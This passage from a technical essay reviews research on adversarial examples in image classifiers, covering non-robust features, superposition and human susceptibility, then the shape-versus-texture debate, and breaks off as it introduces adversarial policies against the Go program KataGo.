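3. They relabelled the picture with the target class. A photograph that people still see as a dog might now carry the label "cat".
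4. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels, and tested it on normal pictures with the correct labels.

In one version, they chose the targets at random. In the other, they followed a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog became a "cat". The table shows the accuracy on normal test pictures.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
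| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7% accuracy with fixed targets is stronger evidence than the higher accuracy with random targets. When targets are random, the visible object is unrelated to the label, so a network that learned only from what people can see should score about 10% on CIFAR-10, the same as random guessing. With fixed targets, such a network should score close to zero, because if every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", it will call normal dogs cats. The actual network had a perfectly reliable visible cue during training and still learned enough from the invisible one to classify many normal pictures correctly.

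The random version also has a weakness, because the alteration may slightly strengthen visible features of the target class. Gabriel Goh, whose analysis Ilyas and colleagues cite, found that a network could get a small amount of test accuracy this way. With fixed targets, this is unlikely to help the network because the visible features mostly point to the original class.

The group concluded that the alterations contain patterns that predict the class in normal photographs but that a small change can reverse. This would also explain why attacks transfer between networks, since two networks trained on similar pictures will tend to find the same patterns. They supported this explanation by training five network designs on the fixed-target pictures. Designs that reached higher accuracy on normal pictures were also fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples.

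Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that every adversarial example works this way. They mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't transfer to other networks and can't be used to train a new network to classify normal pictures.

### Real regularities that people do not use

These results support one part of the narrow-filter reading. An ordinary classifier relies partly on cues that accompanied the target in training but that people don't use to recognise the object, and these cues can be changed without changing the object. The evidence is stronger here than in the pet app's airplane example because the experimenters isolated the cues and trained a network on them.

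The experiment gives weaker support for the other parts of the definition. It doesn't show that the cues are few, or that the network ignores everything else, since a network trained on normal pictures can use the ears, the tail and the invisible patterns together. The invisible patterns are also more reliable than the beetle's cues, which a discarded beer bottle could match. They predict the class in test pictures the network has never seen, but fail when someone deliberately reverses them. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon: people decided which changes shouldn't matter, and the training data don't contain that decision.

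Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that such patterns count as real features. They argue that a meaningless mark stamped on every cat picture would also predict the label, so predicting labels is too weak a test. In their view, a real feature should be useful however a network learns. They built pictures that contained mainly the fragile features used by a classifier trained on labelled data, then trained networks on them with three methods that need no labels: matching differently altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with normal pictures.

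On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across these methods and ordinary labelled training was 0.307 for the fragile features and 0.791 for the robust ones. Adversarial examples transferred well between networks of different designs trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that the fragile features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

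This makes the finding fit the narrow-filter reading a little better, because a cue that only helps with sorting labelled pictures is a narrow one. But it doesn't overturn the earlier result. A faint pattern that hardly affects the picture is of little use to a network learning to fill in hidden patches, even if the pattern predicts "cat" very well. The 43.7% came from normal photographs, so the patterns must occur in them.

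### Interference between features

A rival explanation is that the errors come from how a network stores its features. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more features if their directions are only nearly perpendicular, an arrangement called superposition. This works well when each feature is rare, because few are active at once. But the features interfere, so when one is active, the detectors for others respond slightly.

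If feature i has strength a_i and direction v_i, the reading for feature j is

a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_i · v_j).

The first term is the feature itself and the sum is interference. Suppose the direction for "dog" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. A photograph of a kitchen fully activates three of them, which adds 0.3 to the reading, and the network can learn to disregard readings that low. An attacker who activates all 50 at a strength of only 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, as much as a real dog would. Small activations add up across features in the same way that small changes add up across pixels. The dog detector may therefore track fur, ears and tails, as it should, and still be badly disturbed by the other features.

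In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) first tested the idea in a toy network that compressed 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructed them. They trained 30 versions that differed in how often each feature occurred. When features were rarer, the network packed more of them into the same units, and small attacks did more damage to its reconstructions. The one exception was a dip in vulnerability when the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. Training networks on attacks also made them pack in fewer features. Average interference between features was about twice as high in a non-robust network as in a robust one.

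The next experiments used versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. Nobody can count a real network's features directly, so the experiments used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe a layer's activity with a small number of features from a long list. These descriptions were more accurate for the robust versions, which suggests that their features were less crowded. Attacked pictures also activated more features than normal ones. In the network's last stage, the average number of active features rose from 126 to 351 under a strong attack that alters the picture in many small steps.

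Interference would produce both findings, but fragile cues could too. If resisting attacks means dropping fragile cues, a robust network has fewer features to store and is easier to describe. A jump from 126 to 351 active features might equally mean that the attacker reversed a couple of hundred fragile cues at once. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't say how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from superposition, because they have no way to change the amount of superposition in it. Some of their toy networks were also more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features must matter as well as the number.

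*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026; first version 2025) studies a network that has to pass evidence about classes through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. In the paper's toy task, each input is evidence for exactly one class, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. The experimenter can therefore recompute the right answer after any alteration and check that the network, not the label, is wrong.

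The best attack for moving an answer from class j to class k can be calculated from the network's weights. It changes each input in proportion to the overlap between that input's direction and the difference w_k − w_j, where w_k and w_j are the directions the network uses as evidence for the two classes. The attacks found by a standard search procedure matched this prediction closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions scored 0. The close match is not very surprising, because the toy network is linear, and an attack that follows the gradient in a linear network should end up close to this direction.

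Two other results are stronger evidence for interference. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the researchers found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts. Attacks also transferred between networks that arranged their features similarly. Only 5% transferred when the inputs were unrelated to one another and each network learned its own arrangement, compared with 98% when correlations between inputs forced nearly the same arrangement on every network. Interference can therefore explain transfer even when the data contain no fragile cues.

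Stevinson and colleagues also trained Vision Transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the output. When an attack made a network classify a truck as a car, it also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". They measured how well the overlaps between the class directions predicted such side effects. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, and only 0.16 when it had ten. Restricting the layer to two dimensions cut the network's accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%.

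So interference in the last layer does little to explain why attacks still succeed on a network with plenty of dimensions. One reply is that networks often use fewer dimensions than they have. In a version without the narrow layer, stronger weight decay (a common penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Interference in earlier layers could also contribute, but the study measured it only at the output. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

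### Which observations would tell the two accounts apart?

One approach is to remove the fragile cues from the data and see whether the attacks stop. In the toy task, every input is legitimate evidence for its class, yet attacks still succeeded once the network was cramped, so an adversarial example need not involve a fragile cue. For photographs, the nearest equivalent is another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They took a network already trained to resist attacks and rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features it used. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was considerably more robust than one trained on the originals, as the fragile-cue account predicts.

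Li, Wang and colleagues repeated this with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. In one of their tests, the new network got only about 12% of the attacked pictures right, far fewer than the robust network whose features it had learned. Interference could explain the remaining vulnerability, but so could fragile cues that survived the rebuilding.

A second approach is to keep the data the same and give the network more room to represent its features. If interference causes adversarial examples, attacks should become harder, whereas if fragile cues cause them, attacks should work as well as before, because the cues still predict the class. This is probably the cleanest test, but nobody has yet managed to run it in a large image classifier, for the reason Gorton and Lewis give.

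The mislabelled training set offers a third test. Gorton and Lewis suggest that training on it works because the alterations contain interfering combinations of useful features, but they did not test this. If they are right, a new network should learn much less from the altered pictures when it arranges its features differently from the network the attacker used. The arrangement should matter little if the alterations carry real cues. The five network designs that Ilyas and colleagues compared learned to different degrees, but either account can explain this until someone measures how those networks arrange their features.

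Adversarial training, the usual defence, doesn't help decide between the accounts either, because training a network on attacked pictures would discourage both fragile cues and interference. It has also been only partly successful so far. RobustBench, the standard leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack, which combines four kinds of attack. In its main CIFAR-10 category, which covers 98 networks according to *VanillaBench* (2026), the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, or about 3%. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists five strong entries, taken from the leaderboard in March 2026, that classify 87% to 94% of normal pictures correctly and 63% to 66% of attacked ones. The best score is above 66%, since the five don't include WideResNet-94-16, which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks first. After more than a decade of work, networks near the top of the list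 still lose a quarter or more of their accuracy when attacked.

On present evidence, fragile cues and interference probably both cause adversarial errors. Networks use fragile cues found in ordinary photographs, but interference can fool even a detector that uses none. We can't tell from a single adversarial error which of the two caused it, so we can't conclude from that error that the detector is narrow.

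### Adversarial images shown to people

If people were immune to adversarial examples, that would be stronger evidence that the examples reveal a defect peculiar to networks. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether people are immune in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, with 38 participants. They could not compute an attack on a human brain, so they built alterations that fooled ten networks at once and hoped these would also fool people. They also gave each network a filter that blurred pictures roughly as the eye does. The alterations were larger than usual, at 32 steps out of 255, and people could notice them, but anyone with time to look still recognised the object.

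Each picture appeared for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns that cut processing short. Participants then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog, and made more mistakes on altered pictures than on clean ones. To check that the alterations did more than spoil the picture, the researchers added the same alterations upside down. This preserved the amount of noise but changed the networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. Most participants did worse with the alteration the right way up than upside down: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage.

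Another condition closely resembled the example of the pet app and the airplane. For example, participants saw an airplane altered towards "dog" and had to answer "cat" or "dog". In all three groups, they chose the class that the alteration favoured significantly more than half the time. Since both answers were wrong, general damage to the picture can't explain the preference.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a standardised effect of 0.66 for the brief-exposure design, which is usually considered medium to large. The error rate was about 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the adversarial alterations than with flipped ones. The participant numbers match those of Elsayed and colleagues exactly, in total and for each pair of classes, so this is probably the same data and not an independent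 confirmation.

The other experiments were new and had no time limit. Participants saw two altered copies of one photograph side by side and picked the one that looked more like a cat, for example. The alterations ranged from 2 to 16 steps out of 255.

- In the first of these experiments (389 people), the photograph did show the named class, and one copy was altered to look more like it to the networks and the other less. People's choices leaned towards the networks' by 3 to 5 percentage points.
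- In the second (396 people), the photograph showed something else. One copy was altered towards the named class, and the other carried a mirror image of the same alteration. The lean was 5 to 7 points.
- In the third (389 people), the two copies were altered towards different classes, such as elephant and clock, and neither was the true one. The lean was again 5 to 7 points.

People agreed with the networks roughly 53% to 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they were insensitive to the alterations. They agreed more often when the alterations were larger. The effect is small, but it appeared for every class tested.

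Studies of other kinds of adversarial images disagree about how well people can predict machines' labels. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could do so reliably for a wide range of images, including some that resemble television static. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found only weak agreement between people and machines, which fell almost to chance under tighter controls. The agreement seemed to come partly from educated guesses based on features such as colour. Such guessing is less of a concern in the study by Veerabadran and colleagues, which compared two copies of the same photograph that differed only in a faint alteration.

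Susceptibility to these alterations is therefore not peculiar to machines, and it is hard to treat it as proof that a system consists of narrow filters unless one is willing to say the same of people. The results also qualify the idea that people make no use of the fragile patterns. They seem to respond to some of them faintly, while giving far more weight to the visible object. (The alterations that moved people may be unusual in this respect, since an alteration that fools ten networks through a blurring filter is more likely to contain something meaningful. Veerabadran and colleagues also found closer agreement with people in networks that rely more on shape.)

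Networks are still much more vulnerable to these alterations than people are. Elsayed and colleagues tested their pictures on two networks that, like the participants, had not been used to build the alterations. The attacks succeeded against these networks 57% to 89% of the time, while people with time to look were generally not fooled. The researchers suggest that the brain's feedback connections, which these networks lack, may correct the first impression. Alternatively, unhurried people may be just as vulnerable to some other alteration that can't be found by attacking networks that work so differently from the brain. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to compute an attack from the brain itself, as they already do with networks.

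## Do image classifiers recognise objects by texture?

People can barely see the fragile patterns that adversarial attacks exploit. They can easily see texture but seldom rely on it to recognise objects, so they still recognise a cat without fur. If image classifiers rely mainly on texture, they have something like a narrow filter even on everyday photographs that no attacker has altered.

"Recognising objects by texture" can mean several things. The pet app might answer "cat" when shown a dog-shaped animal in cat fur, which would show a preference for texture when the two cues disagree. It might still rely on the shape of the ears and muzzle to get ordinary photographs right. Or its inner layers might encode the outline even though the final answer makes little use of it. Much of the dispute since 2018 comes from treating evidence about preference as evidence about reliance or encoding.

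### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 of textures, such as elephant skin, from 16 everyday categories. All four networks they tested classified these photographs correctly.

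They then combined pairs of photographs by style transfer, in which a program adjusts a picture step by step, guided by the features a trained network detects in it. The features at each location should resemble those of the cat photograph, while the features that tend to occur together, anywhere in the picture, should match those in the elephant skin. The result has a cat's outline and an elephant's wrinkled grey surface. The group made 1,280 of these cue-conflict pictures.

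Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The score, called shape bias, is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People's shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan. It's hard to call this a confident error, though, because the picture has no agreed right answer, as the participants were told in their instructions.

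The shape bias score leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture, and there are many of these. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) ran a similar test on their own ResNet-50. The network chose the shape's category for 11.7% of the pictures, the texture's for 48.4%, and neither for the other 40% or so. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%.

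A network of the same design can learn to prefer shape. Geirhos and colleagues restyled all of ImageNet to look like randomly chosen paintings, which kept the objects' shapes mostly intact but made texture useless for telling the classes apart. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on those photographs. A network trained on both sets of images and then fine-tuned on the ordinary photographs reached 76.7%.

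### Classification from small patches

Ordinary training may produce this preference for texture because classifying ImageNet images requires little else. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks called BagNets, which compute evidence for every class from each small square patch of an image separately. The network then averages the evidence over all patches and applies softmax. The positions of the patches don't affect the result, so a picture of five loose wheels would provide more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

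With patches 33 pixels wide, each covering about 2% of the image, the BagNet's top five guesses included the right class 87.6% of the time. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's.

The averaging also lets us trace each answer to particular patches. The network often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. It mistook typewriter keys for the keys of handheld computers. It labelled a photograph of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because the edges of some cucumber pieces looked like those of a green apple. VGG-16, which has access to the whole image, also misclassified that photograph.

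BagNets show that local patches are enough to do well on ImageNet, but ordinary networks might also use relationships between distant parts of an image. To check, Brendel and Bethge masked parts of an image one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the effects of masking each part add up exactly to the effect of masking them all, provided that the parts are far enough apart. In VGG-16, this was nearly true for parts more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between distant parts, so a BagNet is a better model of VGG-16 than of those networks.

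These findings support only part of the narrow-filter reading. The cues are small, and some, like the angler's fingers, merely accompany the target, but there are many of them. Brendel and Bethge conclude that networks use "a large number of relatively weak and local statistical regularities", which is closer to the ten thousand small weights of the adversarial example than to a single trigger. A small patch can also show a shape, not only a texture, since a finger, a beak or a printed letter fits into a patch a few dozen pixels across.

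### Crops, blur and the hidden layers

Hermann and colleagues asked whether convolutional networks find texture easier to learn than shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify pictures with conflicting shapes and textures by either the shape or the texture. In one set, each picture showed a large letter made up of small copies of another letter, such as an H built from Fs. Both networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data and training time to learn the large letter.

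The group therefore looked for the cause in how networks are usually trained on ImageNet. A standard method trains the network on random crops, which may cover as little as 8% of the photograph. Such a crop often cuts off the outline of a dog but still contains plenty of fur. When the researchers trained ResNet-50 on crops from the centre of the picture instead, its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

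Combining other changes had larger effects. The researchers kept random crops but randomly distorted the colours, blurred the pictures and added noise, which raised shape bias to 36.1%. Requiring each crop to cover at least 64% of the picture raised it to 48.7%, and stronger distortions with longer training brought it to 62.2%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1% over the whole series, while accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the same classes rose from 22.4% to 30.5%.

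Networks that choose texture also contain information about shape. Hermann and colleagues found that they could extract more shape information from the later layers than the network's answers reflected. *Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) reports that networks learn most of this information in the first few passes through the training data and hold most of it in their last few layers. So a network shown a cat with an elephant's skin texture can answer "elephant" while its features still carry information about the cat's outline.

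### Faults in the cue-conflict test

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that cue-conflict pictures can't show what a network relies on, and finds three faults in the experiment.

- **The textures contain shapes and colours.** In one picture, a boat carries a "chair texture" in which parts of chairs remain visible. This follows from the original definition, under which a crowd of bottles side by side counts as a texture, although each bottle has a shape.
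- **The texture covers the whole picture.** Style transfer also fills the background, while the shape cue exists only where the object is. If a network averages evidence over the image, as a BagNet does, a clock texture that surrounds a small airplane can outweigh the airplane by sheer area.
- **The icons show shapes.** People answered by clicking on silhouettes of the 16 categories, which may have nudged unsure participants towards the shape.

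These faults could distort the size of the difference between people and networks, but they can't account for all of it. Networks of the same design score from about 20% to 81% on this kind of test depending on their training, so the score must reflect something about the networks as well as the pictures.

### Removing one cue at a time

As an alternative, Burgert and colleagues took ordinary photographs, weakened one cue and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories and treated them in four ways:

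1. To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
2. To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
3. To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly preserves strong edges.
4. To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. They chose from a list of category names without icons, and could also answer "not clear". The table shows accuracy on the treated pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture but were trained differently. CLIP is a transformer trained to match pictures with text.

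| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

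Weakening texture cut the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth, while disrupting local shape cut it by nearly three quarters. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict results may have reflected this.

The features a network uses depend on the subject of the pictures. Networks with the same architecture relied more on colour when trained on medical images and more on texture when trained on aerial ones. The aerial result makes sense, since fields and residential areas have no characteristic outline. Even within ImageNet, recognition of classes such as corn, zebra and stone wall depended unusually little on local shape.

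### How far to trust the 28%

Burgert and colleagues mostly selected photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with the highest confidence, which favours the standard ResNet-50 in their comparison. It got 95.4% of the untreated pictures right, more than ConvNeXtV2's 94.0%, although ConvNeXtV2 is much more accurate on ImageNet overall. On the full ImageNet test set, with 1,000 classes, a standard ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy when texture was weakened and 24% when local shape was disrupted. Disrupting local shape still reduced accuracy more, but texture matters more than the results on the selected photographs suggest. Part of the difference probably comes from the more specific labels, because distinguishing dog breeds takes finer detail than distinguishing dogs from trucks.

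The small number of participants matters less. Only about four people saw each version of a photograph, but they completed many trials, and the gap between 76% and 28% is far too large to be due to who happened to take part. But twenty people are too few to show whether CLIP matches human performance.

The scoring rule also treated people and networks differently. A network's answer counted as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 50%, whereas people only had to pick the right word, so the networks' scores depended on confidence as well as accuracy. When the researchers counted each network's top category instead, scores on images with disrupted local shape rose from 28% to 36% for the standard ResNet-50 and from 65% to 75% for ConvNeXtV2, which was close to people's accuracy.

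The most serious problem is that shuffling also adds seams between the pieces. Burgert and colleagues tested for this by drawing the seams from a shuffled picture onto the unshuffled one. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% with the seams alone and 7% with the pieces shuffled, so nearly half of the loss appeared with every piece still in its place. The lines also interrupt some contours, so not all of that loss is a reaction to the lines themselves. ConvNeXtV2 scored 91% and 35% on the same two tests, so the seams explain much less of its loss.

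The seams also make it hard to conclude from this result that a network relies on the arrangement of parts. A BagNet uses only local patches and ignores their arrangement, yet it could also do badly on these pictures. With pieces 37 pixels wide, only about 2% of all possible 33-pixel patches lie wholly inside one piece, and nearly all the others would cross a seam and mix content from different pieces.

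Brendel and Bethge had avoided seams by scrambling pictures with a texture-synthesis program, which rearranges an image while preserving its local statistics. VGG-16's top-five accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on the scrambled pictures, although people found many of them hard to recognise. That test has the opposite weakness, because the program preserves the same statistics that a network like VGG-16 computes.

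### Cleaner cues

Two papers from 2026 try to fix the measurements. In March, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) showed how unclear the cue-conflict pictures are by measuring how well 88 people agreed on what they saw. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures.

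They also criticise the shape-bias ratio. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. A rise in shape bias may therefore mean only that a network has become worse at recognising textures.

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images from 20 classes. Ten classes have a distinctive shape, such as the hourglass, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as brain coral. Each picture isolates one cue as cleanly as possible, and human agreement rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. For each picture, the researchers rank all of ImageNet's labels by the network's scores and record the reciprocal of the right label's rank, so first place gives 1 and second place gives 1/2. The network's shape sensitivity is the average of these values over the shape pictures, and its texture sensitivity is the average over the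 texture pictures. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two.

ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures. Kim and colleagues conclude, in agreement with Burgert's group, that the network doesn't rely strongly on texture. But the 0.49 partly reflects the design, since they chose classes and pictures to make the two cues about equally easy to recognise. The cues also no longer compete within one picture. The test measures how well a network can use shape or texture when it has little else to go on, not which it uses when a photograph contains both.

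### Matching the damage

In July, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) raised a different objection in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They argued that the two losses of accuracy can be compared only if the treatments destroyed similar amounts of useful information. But by Burgert and colleagues' measurements, the bilateral filter left about half of the texture, while 6 × 6 shuffling left about a fifth of the shape.

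This difference alone could reverse a ranking. Suppose that texture contributes 3 points of evidence for "dog" in a normal photograph and shape contributes 2. With the same weights, the network would classify a cue-conflict picture by its texture, 3 points to 2. Halving the texture evidence in the normal photograph leaves 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 points, while cutting the shape evidence to a fifth leaves 3 + 0.4 = 3.4. The damage to shape therefore removes more evidence, even though the network gives texture more weight.

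Jiang and colleagues therefore put both treatments on a common scale, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI). They describe each picture by fixed statistics of its fine and coarse patterns in 21 regions, computed without a neural network. They then find the combinations of these statistics that best separate the 16 categories in the untreated pictures. Let J be the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. Then

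SDI = 1 − J_treated / J_untreated.

If J falls from 2 to 1, for example, the SDI is 0.5.

Jiang and colleagues weakened texture with ordinary blur and disrupted shape by warping the picture as if it were printed on rubber, which leaves no seams. At comparable SDI values, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert's group found.

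The matching may not explain the reversal, however. Jiang and colleagues also report each network's accuracy at one representative strength of each treatment, before any matching. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under warping, and three of the other four networks showed the same order. Most of the reversal therefore came from the change of treatment. A ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy when shape was disrupted by shuffling, compared with 72% when it was disrupted by warping. The two studies may have used differently trained ResNet-50s, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The new way of damaging shape probably matters more than the new way of damaging texture, because Burgert and colleagues had also tried blur in their comparison across subjects and got much the same results as with the bilateral filter.

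Neither new treatment completely separates texture from shape. Blur softens contours as well as fur, so some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may come from fine local shape. Warping bends an ear but leaves it in one piece, so a network that detects ears may still respond to it. The SDI measures damage to a particular set of hand-designed statistics, which may stay the same whether or not the image keeps the information a network uses. Jiang and colleagues accept that their conclusion depends on the treatments, networks and statistics they chose.

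### Where the question stands

The original finding about texture preference holds in a limited form. Older convolutional networks with standard ImageNet training usually choose the texture's category in cue-conflict pictures, but these pictures make the networks' general preference for texture over shape look stronger than it is.

It is still unclear whether classifiers rely mainly on shape or texture to recognise ordinary pictures. The answer changes with the method used to damage shape, and nobody has yet found a method that removes all of one cue and nothing else. Testing the same networks and the same people on shuffled, warped and blurred pictures, at several strengths, would help. If people, like the networks, coped much better with warped pictures than with shuffled ones, shuffling would be the harsher treatment.

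The least disputed finding is that even networks that classify by texture encode information about shape in their later layers. A texture-based answer therefore doesn't show that the network failed to extract the shape.

The cue-conflict and shuffling tests sometimes agree. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a ResNet-34 partly to imitate a network that had learned from an event camera, a sensor that registers only changes in brightness and so mostly records edges. Compared with an ordinary ResNet-34, the resulting network chose shape more often in cue-conflict pictures, and shuffling reduced its performance more. Kihara and colleagues claim only a shift in preference, and they treat the two tests as complementary.

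### Local shape and the narrow filter

If Burgert and colleagues are right that the main cue is local shape, then a network that responds only to skin and fur can no longer serve as the most striking illustration of the narrow-filter reading. The idea that small pieces of an image drive the answer would still stand. A network that responds to an ear, a paw and a muzzle wherever they appear would call a heap of dog parts a dog.

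Whether a cue is a texture or a shape doesn't determine whether relying on it is narrow. Elephant skin is a texture, but it is part of the elephant and a good sign of one. The fingers that classifiers use to recognise a tench are a local shape, but they fit the definition of a narrow filter better because they aren't part of the fish and merely accompanied it in training images. People also use local shape, and lost about a quarter of their accuracy when it was disrupted.

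The detector is also defined as ignoring most other information, which is only loosely true of the standard ResNet-50. It lost some accuracy under every treatment, so it was using some of the information each treatment removed.

Results from newer training methods further weaken the case that classifiers rely mainly on texture. With newer training, ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted, up from 28%, and it also did better under the other three treatments. The newer method trains the network for longer and alters the training pictures more heavily. One technique pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, so some of the improvement may come from training on pictures with seams. But that would hardly explain why the network also does better when texture is weakened. A more likely explanation is that it can use other cues when one is missing.

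Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways. The more accurate networks tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture, and training on mixed or partly masked pictures increased both sensitivities. Newer training methods don't always have this effect, since EfficientNet, despite extensive training, kept only 24% of its accuracy on images with disrupted local shape.

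Training can change the cues a network uses this much without changing its architecture, so a texture-based error tells us more about what the training rewarded than about what such a network can compute. Like the maze agent's mistake about red doors, the error is evidence about perception and doesn't show whether the network performs search.

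## Does adding search remove confident errors?

We can't learn from the errors of image classifiers whether a system that searches would make similar ones, but we can from the errors of Go programs. The strongest Go programs use external search, so we don't have to infer from their behaviour that they search. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A group of connected stones comes off the board when the opponent fills all its liberties, which are the empty points next to it.

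### How KataGo chooses a move

David Wu published the Go program KataGo in 2019. It combines a neural network with a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The neural network has two main output branches, called the policy network and the value network. For any position, the policy network gives each possible move a probability of being the best choice, and the value network, KataGo's evaluator, estimates the chance of winning.

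The search builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position that the tree doesn't contain yet.
2. It adds that position, and the network evaluates it.
3. It updates the average values of all the positions along the path.

When it is KataGo's turn in the tree, the search follows the move c with the highest score

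V(c) + α × P(c) × √N / (1 + n(c)).

Here V(c) is the average value of the positions the search has examined after move c, n(c) is the number of those positions, N is the total across all available moves, and P(c) is the policy network's probability for c. The constant α controls how much the search explores. On the opponent's turns, a matching formula favours moves that are bad for KataGo.

Suppose α is 1 and the search has examined 100 positions. Of these, 95 follow an attacking move with an average value of 0.99 and a policy probability of 90%. The other 5 follow a defensive move with an average value of 0.97 and a probability of 2%. The attacking move scores about 1.08 and the defensive move about 1.00, so the search examines the attacking move again. If it then found a refutation that lowered the attacking move's average value to 0.60, that move's score would drop to about 0.69 and the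 search would examine the defensive move next.

Each repetition of the three steps is called a visit. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo examines about 4,096 positions before it plays, and it generally plays the move with the most visits. "Without search" means a single visit, so the move comes straight from the policy network.

KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts the policy network to predict the moves that the search chose and the value network to predict the results of the games. Both networks therefore learn mostly from positions that arise in these games.

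### An opponent that loses to amateurs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo. These programs could query KataGo's network during training and play, but they could only make legal moves.

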